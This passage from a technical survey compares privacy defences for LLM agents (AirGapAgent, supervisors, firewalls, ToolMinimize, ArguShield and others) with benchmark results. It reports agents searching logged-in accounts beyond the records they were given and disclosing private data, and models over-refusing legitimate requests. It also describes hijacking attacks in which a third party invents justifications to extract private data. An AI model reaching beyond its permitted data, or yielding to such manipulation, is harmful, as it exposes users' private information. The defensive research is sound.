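AirGapAgent: S = M(t, U), then answer = A(q, t, S)

Both models also follow a general privacy instruction, but the protection comes from leaving q, the third party's words, out of the minimiser's input in M(t, U), so they cannot influence what it selects. In the experiments, the minimiser was a language model with a two-step prompt. It first decided from each field's name whether to allow it, giving a short reason, and then copied out the values of the allowed fields.

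Suppose Elena's store has six records when she asks for a table for four on Friday evening.

| Record | Selected | What happens if the restaurant asks |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | The agent gives it |
| Phone number | Yes | The agent gives it |
| Peanut allergy | Yes | The agent gives it |
| Type 2 diabetes | No | The agent has nothing to give |
| Relationship status | No | The agent has nothing to give |
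| Email address | No | The agent asks Elena |

If the restaurant invents a reason to ask about chronic illnesses, the plain agent may be deceived and disclose the user's diabetes. AirGapAgent's conversational model may be just as easy to deceive, but it cannot see the diagnosis, which is not in S.

The restaurant then asks for an email address so that it can send a link for the deposit. The request is reasonable, but the minimiser had not included the address, so the agent asks Elena. If she approves, the agent may share that one record, but it still cannot see her diabetes or relationship status. Bagdasarian and colleagues compare this to an air gap between computer networks, where someone has to carry data across by hand. Elena is now the weak point, because a dishonest restaurant can try to deceive her into approving a request.

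### Results with the models of 2024

Bagdasarian and colleagues used Gemini Ultra to write 20 synthetic user profiles, each with 26 fields covering basic facts, health and lifestyle. They combined these with eight tasks, such as booking a table, preparing for a job interview and asking for film recommendations. Each question asked for one field from one profile during one task, for a total of 20 × 26 × 8 = 4,160 questions. Gemini Ultra also labelled which fields were appropriate to share for each task. The researchers checked the labels, but some were still debatable. For example, a candidate's holiday preferences were labelled as appropriate to share with a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer has to plan shifts.

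The main results come from an easier set of 2,400 questions, with 20 fields and six tasks. The agent chose from four answers, including a refusal. Privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which the agent did not reveal the private value, and utility is the share of appropriate questions that it answered correctly.

| Model | Plain agent's privacy, before and under hijacking | AirGapAgent's privacy, before and under hijacking | Utility without hijacking, plain and AirGapAgent |
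|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4%, 45.2% | 97.2%, 96.7% | 98.9%, 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7%, 37.6% | 97.6%, 92.0% | 74.1%, 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8%, 31.4% | 97.0%, 86.8% | 79.6%, 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9%, 34.8% | 95.7%, 90.9% | 87.1%, 83.2% |

A single hijacking question caused these drops. The researchers also tested Gemini Ultra on six more fields and two more tasks for which the right answer was less obvious. Hijacking reduced the plain agent's privacy from 78.5% to 33.8%, but AirGapAgent's only from 92.8% to 92.5%. AirGapAgent did less well when it had to write its own answers to all 4,160 questions, with 84.2% privacy under hijacking, compared with 31.3% for the plain agent.

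With Gemini Ultra, the separation lowered utility by ten points, mostly because the minimiser left out fields that the task needed. The tests did not include requests to the user, which might have recovered some of this loss but would have interrupted her. Utility also rose under attack, from 79.6% to 100% for the plain GPT-4 agent, so that agent had been refusing proper questions that it could have answered.

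These models are long out of date, but the separation does not depend on how easily a particular model gives in to persuasion.

### What the separation guarantees

AirGapAgent guarantees that the third party cannot change which data the minimiser selects, but the minimiser can still select the wrong data. Across all fields and tasks, it left out 90% of the values that the agent should not have shared. It did worst on weekly exercise hours, which it left out only 40% of the time, and age, which it left out 50% of the time.

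Once a private value is in the selected data S, only the conversational model's judgement protects it, and hijacking defeats that judgement, which is why AirGapAgent's privacy fell at all under attack. The selection also gets worse when the user describes the task vaguely. A shared field can also reveal a hidden one, as an email address often reveals a name.

Correctly selected records are also at risk. Someone posing as a restaurant could obtain Elena's name, number and allergy, and the separation only prevents them from obtaining anything more.

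The experiments also used records that each contained only one fact. In Elena's real email, the date of the dinner and the news of Tom's separation are in the same thread, so a minimiser that can only pass or withhold a whole item must either reveal the separation or withhold the date. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other unsolved problems. One is working out from an ordinary-language description what data a task needs. Another is limiting an agent's permissions without burdening the user when nobody knows at the outset exactly what the agent will need.

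### Supervisors that reason about information flows

AirGapAgent's minimiser has to predict what the third party will ask for. In many tasks, though, the third party presents a form, so the assistant can see what is requested. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of deciding which fields to fill in.

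In the simplest design, one model fills in the form and leaves blank whatever it considers inappropriate. The other designs add a supervisor, a separate model call that decides whether to approve each field. The model that fills in the form sees only the approved fields. The supervisor may answer yes or no directly, or give its reasons first. In the most elaborate version, it writes an information flow card, which states the flow's purpose and its parameters under contextual integrity, and then judges the flow against the applicable norms. It can also ask the user.

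The benchmark contains 126 synthetic forms for 14 purposes, such as opening a bank account or subscribing to a shop's newsletter. Eight people judged which of 51 types of information each purpose required, and a type counted as necessary only if none of them disagreed. For some forms, the researchers replaced these judgements with what US law requires. In the table, leakage is the share of fields that should have stayed blank but did not, and utility is the share of necessary fields that the assistant filled in correctly.

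| Model | No supervisor: leakage, utility | Yes-or-no supervisor: leakage, utility | Flow-card supervisor: leakage, utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 21%, 79% | 3%, 82% | 1%, 86% |
| Gemini Pro | 46%, 71% | 1%, 66% | 4%, 72% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 100%, 90% | 0%, 66% | 0%, 66% |
| Mistral Large | 31%, 88% | 1%, 76% | 1%, 84% |
| Mistral Small | 77%, 72% | 38%, 84% | 6%, 81% |

Giving the decision to a separate supervisor provided almost all of the protection for most of these models. The flow card mainly helped Gemini and Mistral Large fill in more of the necessary fields. Mistral Small was the exception. Its yes-or-no supervisor still let through 38% of what it should have stopped, and the flow card cut this to 6%.

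A supervisor that reads the form can make a more precise decision than one that sees only the task, but it loses AirGapAgent's isolation. The third party writes the form's title, description and field names, and could put a false justification in them. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did not test malicious forms, but suggest adding AirGapAgent's methods to protect against them.

### Firewalls between agents

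A detail can be useful to the task but too private to share in full. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that puts two filters, or firewalls, around the assistant to generalise such details and restrict what the other party can say.

The data abstraction firewall sits between the assistant and the user's records. Whenever the assistant looks something up, a model rewrites the result according to rules for that kind of task. In travel planning, a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The rewriting model receives the record and the rules, but not the other party's messages or the assistant's query, so an outsider cannot influence it.

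The language converter filters incoming messages. A model turns each message into named fields, such as a price or a star rating, and ordinary code then deletes every field and value that is not on a fixed list. Hotel names and other free text become labels such as hotel_1, and software puts the real names back in the assistant's reply. If a travel company's agent asks for a list of prescriptions and invents a medical reason, the assistant sees neither the request nor the reason, because there is no permitted field for either.

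A language model derived both sets of rules from sample conversations. It wrote the abstraction rules by comparing harmless conversations with ones in which the outside agent tried to extract private data.

The main tests used 864 attacks on assistants dealing with travel, property and insurance. This table shows results for GPT-5 on travel planning. A privacy attack succeeds if the outside agent obtains the information it was after. Coverage is the share of the task's goals that the final plan met.

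| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 98.8% |
| Language converter only | 20.7% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 95.6% |

The converter reduced leakage more than data abstraction did, although it leaves the user's records untouched, so much of what an assistant discloses evidently depends on what the other party can ask. In the travel domain, using both firewalls together also cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 55.8% to 7.3% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 67.2% to 9.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Gemini's coverage fell by about four points. Protection was weaker outside travel, and across all three domains 16.8% of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded.

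Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent to the travel tasks and ran it with GPT-5. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against AirGapAgent and 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls. For details that were both private and useful to the task, the rates were 76.2% and 23.8%.

The comparison overstates the advantage of generalising over selecting. AirGapAgent has nothing like the language converter, so a fairer comparison is with data abstraction alone, which let through 29.3% in a similar test. The comparison also used the same two user profiles that the firewall rules were derived from, but this probably matters little because the rules worked almost as well on new profiles. More surprisingly, AirGapAgent leaked 64.6% of the details unrelated to travel, which a good selection would have withheld. The adapted minimiser may have passed too much because its task description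 was broad, covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance.

When the firewalls failed to protect privacy, it was usually because a rule allowed too much detail. For example, an assistant told an insurer about "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In other cases, a permitted field, such as recent insurance claims, contained free text with further details. The converter also needs a task with a predictable vocabulary, so it suits hotel bookings but not open-ended work such as writing code together. It cannot check whether a price in a valid field is true.

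### Privacy modules in 2026

Later designs extend the idea of a separate privacy module to other kinds of data and to longer tasks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, apply it to what is on the user's screen. Many agents send a remote model the full structure of the screen, including notifications and other windows, even if the task is only to answer an email. MINIM is a small model on the user's device that gives each screen element two scores from 0 to 10, one for sensitivity, s, and one for how necessary it is to the task, n. Fixed thresholds then decide what the remote model sees:

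- If n is low, the program removes the element.
- If n is high and s is high, it replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder.
- If n is high and s is low, it keeps the element unchanged.

In training, each error in predicting n has the weight

1 + λ × (s / 10) × (1 − n / 10)

With λ set to 1 for illustration, an error on a login code that the task does not need (s = 10, n = 0) counts twice as much as one on a harmless menu (s = 0). Training therefore penalises errors most on elements that are sensitive and irrelevant to the task. Yu and colleagues built 5,403 pairs of screens and tasks from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, and report that MINIM greatly reduces leakage while keeping the necessary buttons and text. They assume that the recipient collects what it is sent but does not attack. MINIM has to read the screen, where a website can display any text, so it lacks AirGapAgent's isolation.

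*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that follow one another over several days. Before an agent acts, a planning stage traces where each piece of data came from and why the user has it. It then estimates what the recipient already knows and could infer, and decides whether to carry out a reduced version of the plan, block it or ask the user.

The benchmark used to test PrivacyFlow has 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Without the planning stage, six models avoided privacy violations in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This gap is expected because a model that avoids violations in 89.5% of tasks has about a 51% chance of completing six independent tasks without one (0.895⁶). PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a violation by 22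 to 55 percentage points. A simple privacy instruction in the prompt changed the rate for individual tasks by at most 3.2 points.

The planning stage relies on the model's judgement and reads the same emails as the rest of the agent. The main tests did not include deliberate manipulation, so they show that PrivacyFlow reduces careless disclosure but not that it withstands hijacking. Staab and colleagues found that letting it ask the user helped it complete more tasks but gave the user more decisions to make.

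### Training the agent itself

Other researchers leave all the data with the agent and train it to disclose less. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, train agents for situations such as negotiating rent, where the other side can exploit what it learns. After each reply, an opposing model that has seen only the conversation tries to work out the user's private facts. The agent's reward is

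R = U − 0.5 × L

U is progress on the task, and L is the share of private facts the opponent could recover, with each fact weighted by the harm it could do. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Task progress, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1%, 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5%, 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5%, 59.5% |

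Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3% on the same test, so a small trained model can match or beat a much larger one at avoiding leaks. The trained agents kept most of their improvement against an opponent they had not trained against. The remaining leaks mostly came from agents adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

Under this reward, a reply that raises task progress from 0.33 to 1 earns more even if it reveals every private fact, because the gain of 0.67 exceeds the maximum penalty of 0.5. These leakage figures also cover only single replies, so they don't measure how much a determined opponent could extract by asking repeatedly.

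Two other works from May 2026 train models directly on contextual integrity. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on a public benchmark. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a model learns from its own outputs, with separate guidance for keeping what a task needs and for withholding the rest. Such training could improve the conversational half of AirGapAgent, which has to protect whatever the minimiser wrongly lets through. It cannot replace the separation between the two halves, because a trained agent that holds all the records can still disclose any of them.

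### Records the agent can still reach

Selecting records protects the user only if the agent has no other way to reach the rest. A web agent often has another way, because it works in a browser logged in to the user's accounts. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a website asks for something missing from the records the user has provided.

In one scenario, the user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent notes on the item, the date and the reason. The shop's form also requires a detail that is in her account but not in her notes. Even without hidden instructions or false emergencies on the website, the agents often searched the account, read other private records, and put some of that information into optional fields that the form presented as helpful.

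The researchers ran four such scenarios with three agent programs and models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, successful submissions revealed 38.6% of the private details about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. They scored 36.2% on a combined measure of how many kinds of information about the user they disclosed and how sensitive it was. In the job application scenario, three models made up an email address instead of looking for the real one, which protected the user's data but spoiled the application.

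Telling the agents which sources they could use raised the share of runs that succeeded without an unauthorised disclosure only from 10.3% to 23.3%, and fewer than a third of all runs succeeded. A developer who wants AirGapAgent's guarantee therefore has to block access to the other sources, for example by running the agent in a browser that is not logged in.

If the task requires a login, software can still check the form before the agent submits it. Cheong and colleagues had a separate model, GPT-5.5, compare each form with the user's notes and clear any optional field whose content did not come from the notes. This cut the disclosure score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the share of other people's details revealed from 43.9% to 1.4%. The success rate stayed at 65%. The check left required fields unchanged, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in them. Because the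 check runs after the agent has read the records, it also cannot keep them from the provider of a remote model.

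## Rewriting tool calls before they are sent

Clearing a form's optional fields does not protect a private detail in a required one. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) presents a minimiser that can also rewrite the text inside a field. The minimiser runs after the assistant's model writes a tool call and before the call reaches the tool's operator, so it works with existing models and tools.

### How often agents overshare in tool calls

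To measure the size of the problem, Li and Xu first wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Each request involved one or two of five tools (weather, calendar, search, email and maps). The researchers labelled which private details each tool needed. They then tested three models on the requests, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with an explicit instruction, including examples, to limit private data.

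| Model | Calls with an unnecessary detail, before and after the instruction | Unnecessary details sent, before and after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5%, 36.0% | 40.9%, 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5%, 50.0% | 34.9%, 20.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0%, 76.2% | 38.9%, 33.3% |

All three models put "Couples Counseling" and the therapist's name in the title of a calendar event. All three also told the manager about the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks.

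The study is small. Twenty requests with one or two tools each should produce about 40 calls at most, so four calls can change a percentage by ten points or more. Some labels are also open to dispute. Li and Xu's examples of oversharing include a Social Security number and an income sent to an accountant, who may well need both. The instruction failed on five kinds of request, including searches about addiction, bankruptcy and sexual health clinics. In these cases the private fact is almost the request itself, so it is hard to leave out.

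### The same problem in 2026 models

The makers of these three models have since replaced them. In November, Fu and Fu (2026) ran a similar test on four newer models for *ArguShield*, using 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They labelled each value an agent might put in a call as safe to send, needing the user's confirmation, or off limits. In this table, leakage is the share of values in the last two groups that the agent sent without asking. The figures are for the 60 ordinary tasks, and results for the 60 stricter ones were similar.

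| Model | No protection: leakage, tasks completed | Privacy instruction: leakage, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77%, 98% | 0%, 55% |
| GLM-5.1 | 88%, 97% | 7%, 75% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 83%, 93% | 5%, 82% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87%, 100% | 2%, 87% |

Without protection, the newer models still send most of what they should hold back. But they respond to a privacy instruction far more strongly than the older models did, and the instruction now makes them remove too much. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaked nothing but failed almost half of its tasks. Better models may not explain the whole change, because the two studies used different tasks and instructions, and one counted calls while the other counted values.

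A larger test, *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result for unprotected agents. It ran nine agents on multi-step business tasks with no attacker present and recorded what each tool received. On the tasks written to include private data, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. In support tickets, however, they still disclosed 51% of the private facts that the tickets did not need. In messages handing work to another team, the figure was 35%. A fact may be needed in one place but not another; a patient's symptom, for example, belongs in the clinical record but not in the payment note for the same visit.

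Free-text fields make this easy. Fu and Fu cite a finding that 36.9% of 2,344 tool specifications for custom versions of ChatGPT had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context".

### Shortening a hospital address to a city

Every tool has a schema, a machine-readable list of its fields that gives each field's type and description and whether it is required. Many developers publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside software. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits. The example weather tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has one required field, location, with the description "City name or zip code". The field accepts any text, so a call containing a full street address is still valid.

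In Li and Xu's main example, a user asks for next Thursday's weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The assistant calls a weather service and puts the hospital's name and full address in the location field, so the service's operator can guess that she has cancer. ToolMinimize processes this call in four stages.

The program first classifies the private details in each field. It finds most of them without a language model, using more than 40 patterns and a set of rules for extracting names. It also uses lists of sensitive places and professions to find some implied details, so a "bankruptcy attorney" counts as financial information. In tests on 60 scenarios, these lists and related checks added only four detections to the 460 that the program had already made. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well it would find implied details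 that are not on its lists.

Next, it scores the call's exposure. The score adds up a product for each private detail p:

cost = Σ S(p) × E × N(p)

S is the detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. Identifiers and health or financial details score 4, and locations and family relationships score 3. E depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 for software on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-processing contract and 1.0 for one without. N is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it does not.

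| Detail in the location field | S | E | N | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1275 York Avenue | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode 10065 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total before rewriting | | | | 10 |
| "New York, NY", after rewriting | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The same call would score 8 if the weather company had a data-processing contract, and 2 if the tool ran on the user's device. The formula scores each detail separately, so it adds nothing extra when a name and a diagnosis are sent together.

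The third stage decides what to do with each field. The program drops optional fields that contain private details. For required fields, it follows rules for the type of tool. Weather locations become cities, calendar titles become generic ones, and search queries lose personal identifiers. For unfamiliar tools, it applies a general rule that makes very sensitive free text vaguer. This rule covered 62% of the test scenarios.

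Finally, the program rewrites the call by removing a field, generalising its value, truncating it or substituting another. Truncation rounds map coordinates or shortens a nine-digit US postcode to five digits. Substitution inserts an invented value in the right format, such as user@example.com. This keeps the call valid, but if the tool sends a confirmation to that address, the user won't receive it.

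In this example, the weather service receives "New York, NY" and the date. The forecast should be the same as before.

### A required field and the details inside it

A tool can require a field without needing everything an assistant puts in it. Li and Xu ask developers to record in the schema how much the tool needs, using an annotation called minimum_necessary. For the weather tool, the annotation would specify that a city is enough for the location field. The worked example assumes the developer has added it.

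If the annotation is missing, the scoring rule treats all required fields as necessary and all optional ones as unnecessary. The hospital's address would then incur no penalty, because it is in a required field. ToolMinimize would still shorten the address under its rule for weather tools, but the score would not improve.

Email causes the same problem even with annotations. An email needs a body, so the schema marks the body as necessary, and every detail in it then counts as necessary. In the main test set, 18 of 73 calls scored zero for this reason, all emails or other messages. A sentence about the user's recent job loss added nothing to the score and was left in.

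Li and Xu therefore added an optional step in which GPT-4o labels each detail the classifier has found as necessary or unnecessary for the user's task. The program removes the unnecessary details and keeps the surrounding text. Across 90 scenarios, the average cost reduction rose from 71.1% to 90.9%. It reached 100% for all 14 emails and seven other messages. For map requests, it fell from 100% to 80% because directions need a start and a destination, which GPT-4o labelled as necessary.

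The 100% for emails does not show that GPT-4o judged correctly. Its judgements determine both which details count towards the cost and which ones the program removes, so the cost will normally fall to zero even if they are wrong. GPT-4o is also a remote model, so this step can send private details to a new recipient. Li and Xu do not report testing a local model instead.

### Asking about values the user did not supply

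Fu and Fu's ArguShield checks where each value in a tool call came from. A date that the user typed in her request is usually safe to send, but a passport number that the agent copied from her profile needs more justification. The program also checks whether the task needs the value and whether the recipient should have it. It then applies fixed rules to send the value, hold it until the user approves, or remove it.

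Across the four models, average leakage fell from 84% to 9% on ordinary tasks and from 76% to 6% on stricter ones. The agents still completed 97% of tasks if the user approved every request, and 93% if the user refused every request. Under the privacy instruction, they completed about 75% of ordinary tasks and 69% of stricter ones, so approval explains little of the advantage. About a fifth of the values in completed tasks required asking the user a question. Allowing at most one approval reduced the number of approved values by about 41% without lowering the completion rate, although the users were simulated and never misunderstood a question.

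Most of the remaining leaks were minor. On ordinary tasks, the program let through 55% of the preferences, scheduling details and similar values that it should have withheld, but only 2% of the medical, financial, legal and identity data.

When Fu and Fu removed one check at a time, leakage rose most without the recipient check and also sharply without the source check. Removing the check on what the task needs hardly changed leakage, but the program then asked the user more often. This suggests that a minimiser can prevent many leaks just by checking where a value came from and where it is going.

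ArguShield can only send, hold or remove a value. It cannot shorten a hospital address to a city, so the weather request would either expose the hospital or have no location.

### Results on live calls

Most of the ToolMinimize tests used simulated tool calls. To check the results, Li and Xu also ran 90 scenarios through three real models, which produced 307 calls. The last column of the table gives the average cost per scenario.

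| Model | Cost reduction | Cost reduction with GPT-4o judging details | Cost before and after, without GPT-4o judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 94.1% | 3.95, 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet | 92.0% | 95.6% | 5.20, 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 3.05, 0.57 |

These figures cover only the details that the classifier found. Anything it missed was sent unchanged and left out of the cost score both before and after rewriting, so a 92% reduction in the score does not mean that 92% of the private data stayed on the trusted side. In its standard form, the classifier found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and Social Security numbers. Adding a named-entity model raised this to 73.9% and took 26 milliseconds longer. The figures also don't show how well the cost score reflects actual harm.

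The live calls were also much less revealing before they were rewritten. The simulated calls had an average cost of 11.68, almost three times the live average of 4.10, because the simulation filled in every optional field. The paper's 73.6% reduction for simulated calls appears to be an average of the reductions in each scenario, so it isn't directly comparable with the higher live results. The simulated reduction would be 95% if it were calculated from average costs, as the live figures are.

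Li and Xu then tried 25 schemas from public MCP servers, including those of GitHub, Shopify and Zoom. None had a minimum_necessary annotation, but the score for private details sent still fell by 79.0% over 53 scenarios. If they applied their scoring rule as written, private details in required fields added nothing to the score here, so the 79.0% mostly reflects the removal of optional fields. Fu and Fu tested ArguShield on 26 schemas from public MCP servers and measured what the tools received. ArguShield reduced the number of tasks that leaked something from 24 of 26 to one, and the agent completed all 26 with it.

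Speed is rarely a problem. ToolMinimize takes a median of 1.77 milliseconds per call, so a task with ten calls would take about 18 milliseconds longer. Before the researchers set a two-second limit, the slowest 1% of calls took at least 10.8 seconds because of long and deeply nested data. The GPT-4o step adds about 800 milliseconds per call, so it makes sense to reserve it for free-text fields.

### Valid calls that no longer work

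Li and Xu report that 100% of the live calls remained valid after rewriting, meaning that each call still matched its schema and contained everything labelled as necessary. A call can meet both conditions and still be useless to the user. On 50 scenarios based on another research group's format, the cost fell by 89.1%, but only 60% of the scenarios kept every necessary detail.

The researchers therefore ran 20 tasks on mock versions of the tools and compared the results of the rewritten calls with those of the original calls. Sixteen tasks gave equivalent results. The four failures were all map requests. ToolMinimize had removed addresses that the map service required, because the schemas had no annotation to protect them. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%.

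An annotation would have fixed these four calls by letting the addresses through, but it would not have made the calls private. If someone asks for directions from home to a rehabilitation clinic, the map service needs the information she wants to hide. Li and Xu suggest giving the neighbourhood instead of the building, which discloses less, but the directions then take her only part of the way. An assistant could avoid this trade-off by planning the route on the device with a downloaded map, or it could tell her what the request will reveal to the service and let her decide.

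### Blocking calls and tracking labels

Other systems control tool calls without changing the values in them. PrivacyChecker, for example, works out the contextual-integrity parameters of each information flow, then allows or blocks the whole call. Li and Xu compared blocking with rewriting on 60 simulated scenarios.

| Method | Average cost remaining | Scenarios with a valid call |
|---|---|---|
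| No protection | 11.68 | 100% |
| Detecting and redacting personal data | 4.29 | 100% |
| Blocking any highly sensitive data | 0.47 | 3% |
| Blocking only health and financial data | 3.97 | 37% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 100% |

The 3% results from how Li and Xu set up the test. Their version of PrivacyChecker blocks every call that would send highly sensitive data to an outside company, and 97% of the scenarios contain such data. A system that judged each flow in context would presumably allow some of these calls. The paper also includes AudAgent, which turns written privacy policies into rules and blocks actions that violate them. AudAgent's results are identical to those with no protection, but the table lists it as only detecting problems, so these results do not show how well its blocking would work.

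Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, the label tracking mentioned earlier, to builders who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. One such system, Fides from Microsoft Research, labels data by who may receive it (confidentiality) and whether its source is trustworthy (integrity). If an assistant reads Elena's diabetes diagnosis in her health notes and uses it in a web search, the query inherits a health label and the system can refuse to send it. This works even if the model describes the condition in words no detector would recognise.

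| Situation | Blocking | Label tracking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather call contains a hospital's address | Sends all of it or nothing | Sends all of it or nothing | Sends the city |
| The agent describes a diagnosis in unusual words | Stops it only if the detector recognises it | Stops it if the label forbids this recipient | Removes it only if the detector recognises it |
| A web page tells the agent to email a private file to a stranger | Stops it if a rule covers that recipient | Stops it because of the file's label | May remove some details, but still sends the email |

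Of the three methods, only rewriting can let a legitimate call proceed when it contains too much user data. Blocking is the simplest way to stop a call that should not happen. Label tracking can follow data through several steps and resist hidden instructions, a threat that Li and Xu exclude from ToolMinimize's scope.

The methods can be combined: labels could determine which recipients may receive health data, and a rewriter could then reduce what each one gets. Li and Xu leave this combination to future work, naming CaMeL, a label-tracking system from Google and ETH Zurich, as one candidate. The combined system would need a rule for when a generalised value is safe to release, because a value such as "New York, NY" would inherit the label of the hospital address it came from.

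### Privacy annotations in tool schemas

Li and Xu estimate that writing the minimum_necessary annotation would take 5 to 15 minutes per tool. They also propose a privacy label for each field, a statement of who operates the tool and how far to trust it, and a way for the assistant and the tool to agree on how long the operator may keep the data.

MCP had adopted none of these by late November 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the current version of 28 July, lists no privacy annotation, and neither does the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. Developers can now define a tool's fields with any keyword from the 2020 edition of the JSON Schema standard, so they could make a weather tool accept only cities from a fixed list. This would keep out a hospital's address without any privacy label.

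MCP's existing annotations describe what a tool does, such as whether it only reads data or can delete it. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported five open proposals for new or related annotations, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The draft mainly concerns labels for the data that tools return. Such labels would help a label-tracking system but would not indicate how precise a location the weather service needs. The proposal was still a draft in April, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The next version of the standard is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals for it must be final about two and a half months earlier, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

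A minimiser has more to check with some of the newer features. A tool can now respond to a call by asking for more information, such as a username, and the assistant sends the answer in a separate part of its next request. A minimiser that reads only the original fields would miss it. Developers can also have the assistant copy a field into the message's headers, which companies that relay the traffic can read. The specification advises against doing this with passwords or personal data. A draft extension would let the assistant's software upload a large file directly to storage. The tool call would contain only the file's name, type and size, so a minimiser would have to inspect the file before the upload.

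Whether an assistant can trust an annotation depends on who wrote it. A shop that wants customers' birth dates could mark the field as necessary, and under MCP, assistants are not supposed to trust annotations from servers they do not already trust. Li and Xu suggest community-maintained registries, so that the recipient would not decide which fields are necessary. An easier option for a company that runs both the assistant and the tools is to put its own annotations in MCP's general-purpose metadata. It can do this today, although other companies' assistants will ignore the annotations.

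## Measuring leakage and task success

A leakage rate depends on what the tester counts as a leak, which requests the test contains, and who or what judges whether a detail leaked. Published rates for the same minimiser can therefore differ several-fold. A developer choosing between minimisers should run them all on the same test, using requests like those the assistant will handle.

### A test procedure

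1. Fix the recipient and the task. The same detail can be necessary for one recipient and a leak to another.
2. Before running anything, mark each private detail as essential or non-essential for that recipient. Two people should do this separately and set aside the details they disagree on.
3. Run three baselines on the same requests. Sending everything gives the best result to expect. Sending nothing measures what the local model can do alone, and plain redaction may turn out to be good enough.
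4. Count over-disclosure and over-removal, both by detail and by request, and read the worst cases.
5. Carry out each task to the end, several times, and check the result.

The second step is difficult. Li and Xu had GPT-4o and Claude mark the private details in 35 tool calls. GPT-4o marked 5.3 per call and Claude marked 7.6, while the researchers marked 3.4. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a person review 157 details that models had labelled as protected. The reviewer accepted 94.3% of the labels but rejected others because, for example, they thought hotel staff could reasonably know some of a guest's preferences.

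### One hundred bookings

Suppose a developer tests two minimisers, A and B, on 100 invented requests like Elena's. A remote model receives each minimised request and plans the booking, which the assistant then makes on a mock platform. Each original request has five essential details (date, time, party size, area and an allergy) and four private ones that the model does not need.

| | Private details sent, of 400 | Requests with a leak | Most details leaked from one request | Essential details kept, of 500 | Correct bookings |
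|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 400 (100%) | 100 | 4 | 500 (100%) | 94 |
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Plain redaction | 120 (30%) | 70 | 3 | 400 (80%) | 72 |
| Minimiser A | 20 (5%) | 20 | 1 | 490 (98%) | 90 |
| Minimiser B | 20 (5%) | 5 | 4 | 490 (98%) | 90 |

A and B leak the same number of details, but A leaks in four times as many requests. Counting requests therefore makes A look worse, even though it never reveals more than one detail about anyone, while B reveals everything about five people. B might fail whenever someone pastes in a whole email thread, which would repeatedly expose the users who do this.

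Neither A nor B is better in general. B puts fewer people at risk if a single detail can do serious harm, but A is safer if the danger comes from combining details. The developer has to read the 20 details leaked in each case to decide, because A's might all be diagnoses.

Six bookings fail even when the remote model receives all the data, so minimisation accounts for a net loss of four. The developer should compare results request by request, because that net loss could mean that minimisation broke seven bookings while three that had failed with all the data happened to succeed.

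One hundred requests are also too few to estimate a leak rate precisely. If a minimiser leaks in five of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Even if it leaks in none, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

### The two leakage rates for PAPILLON

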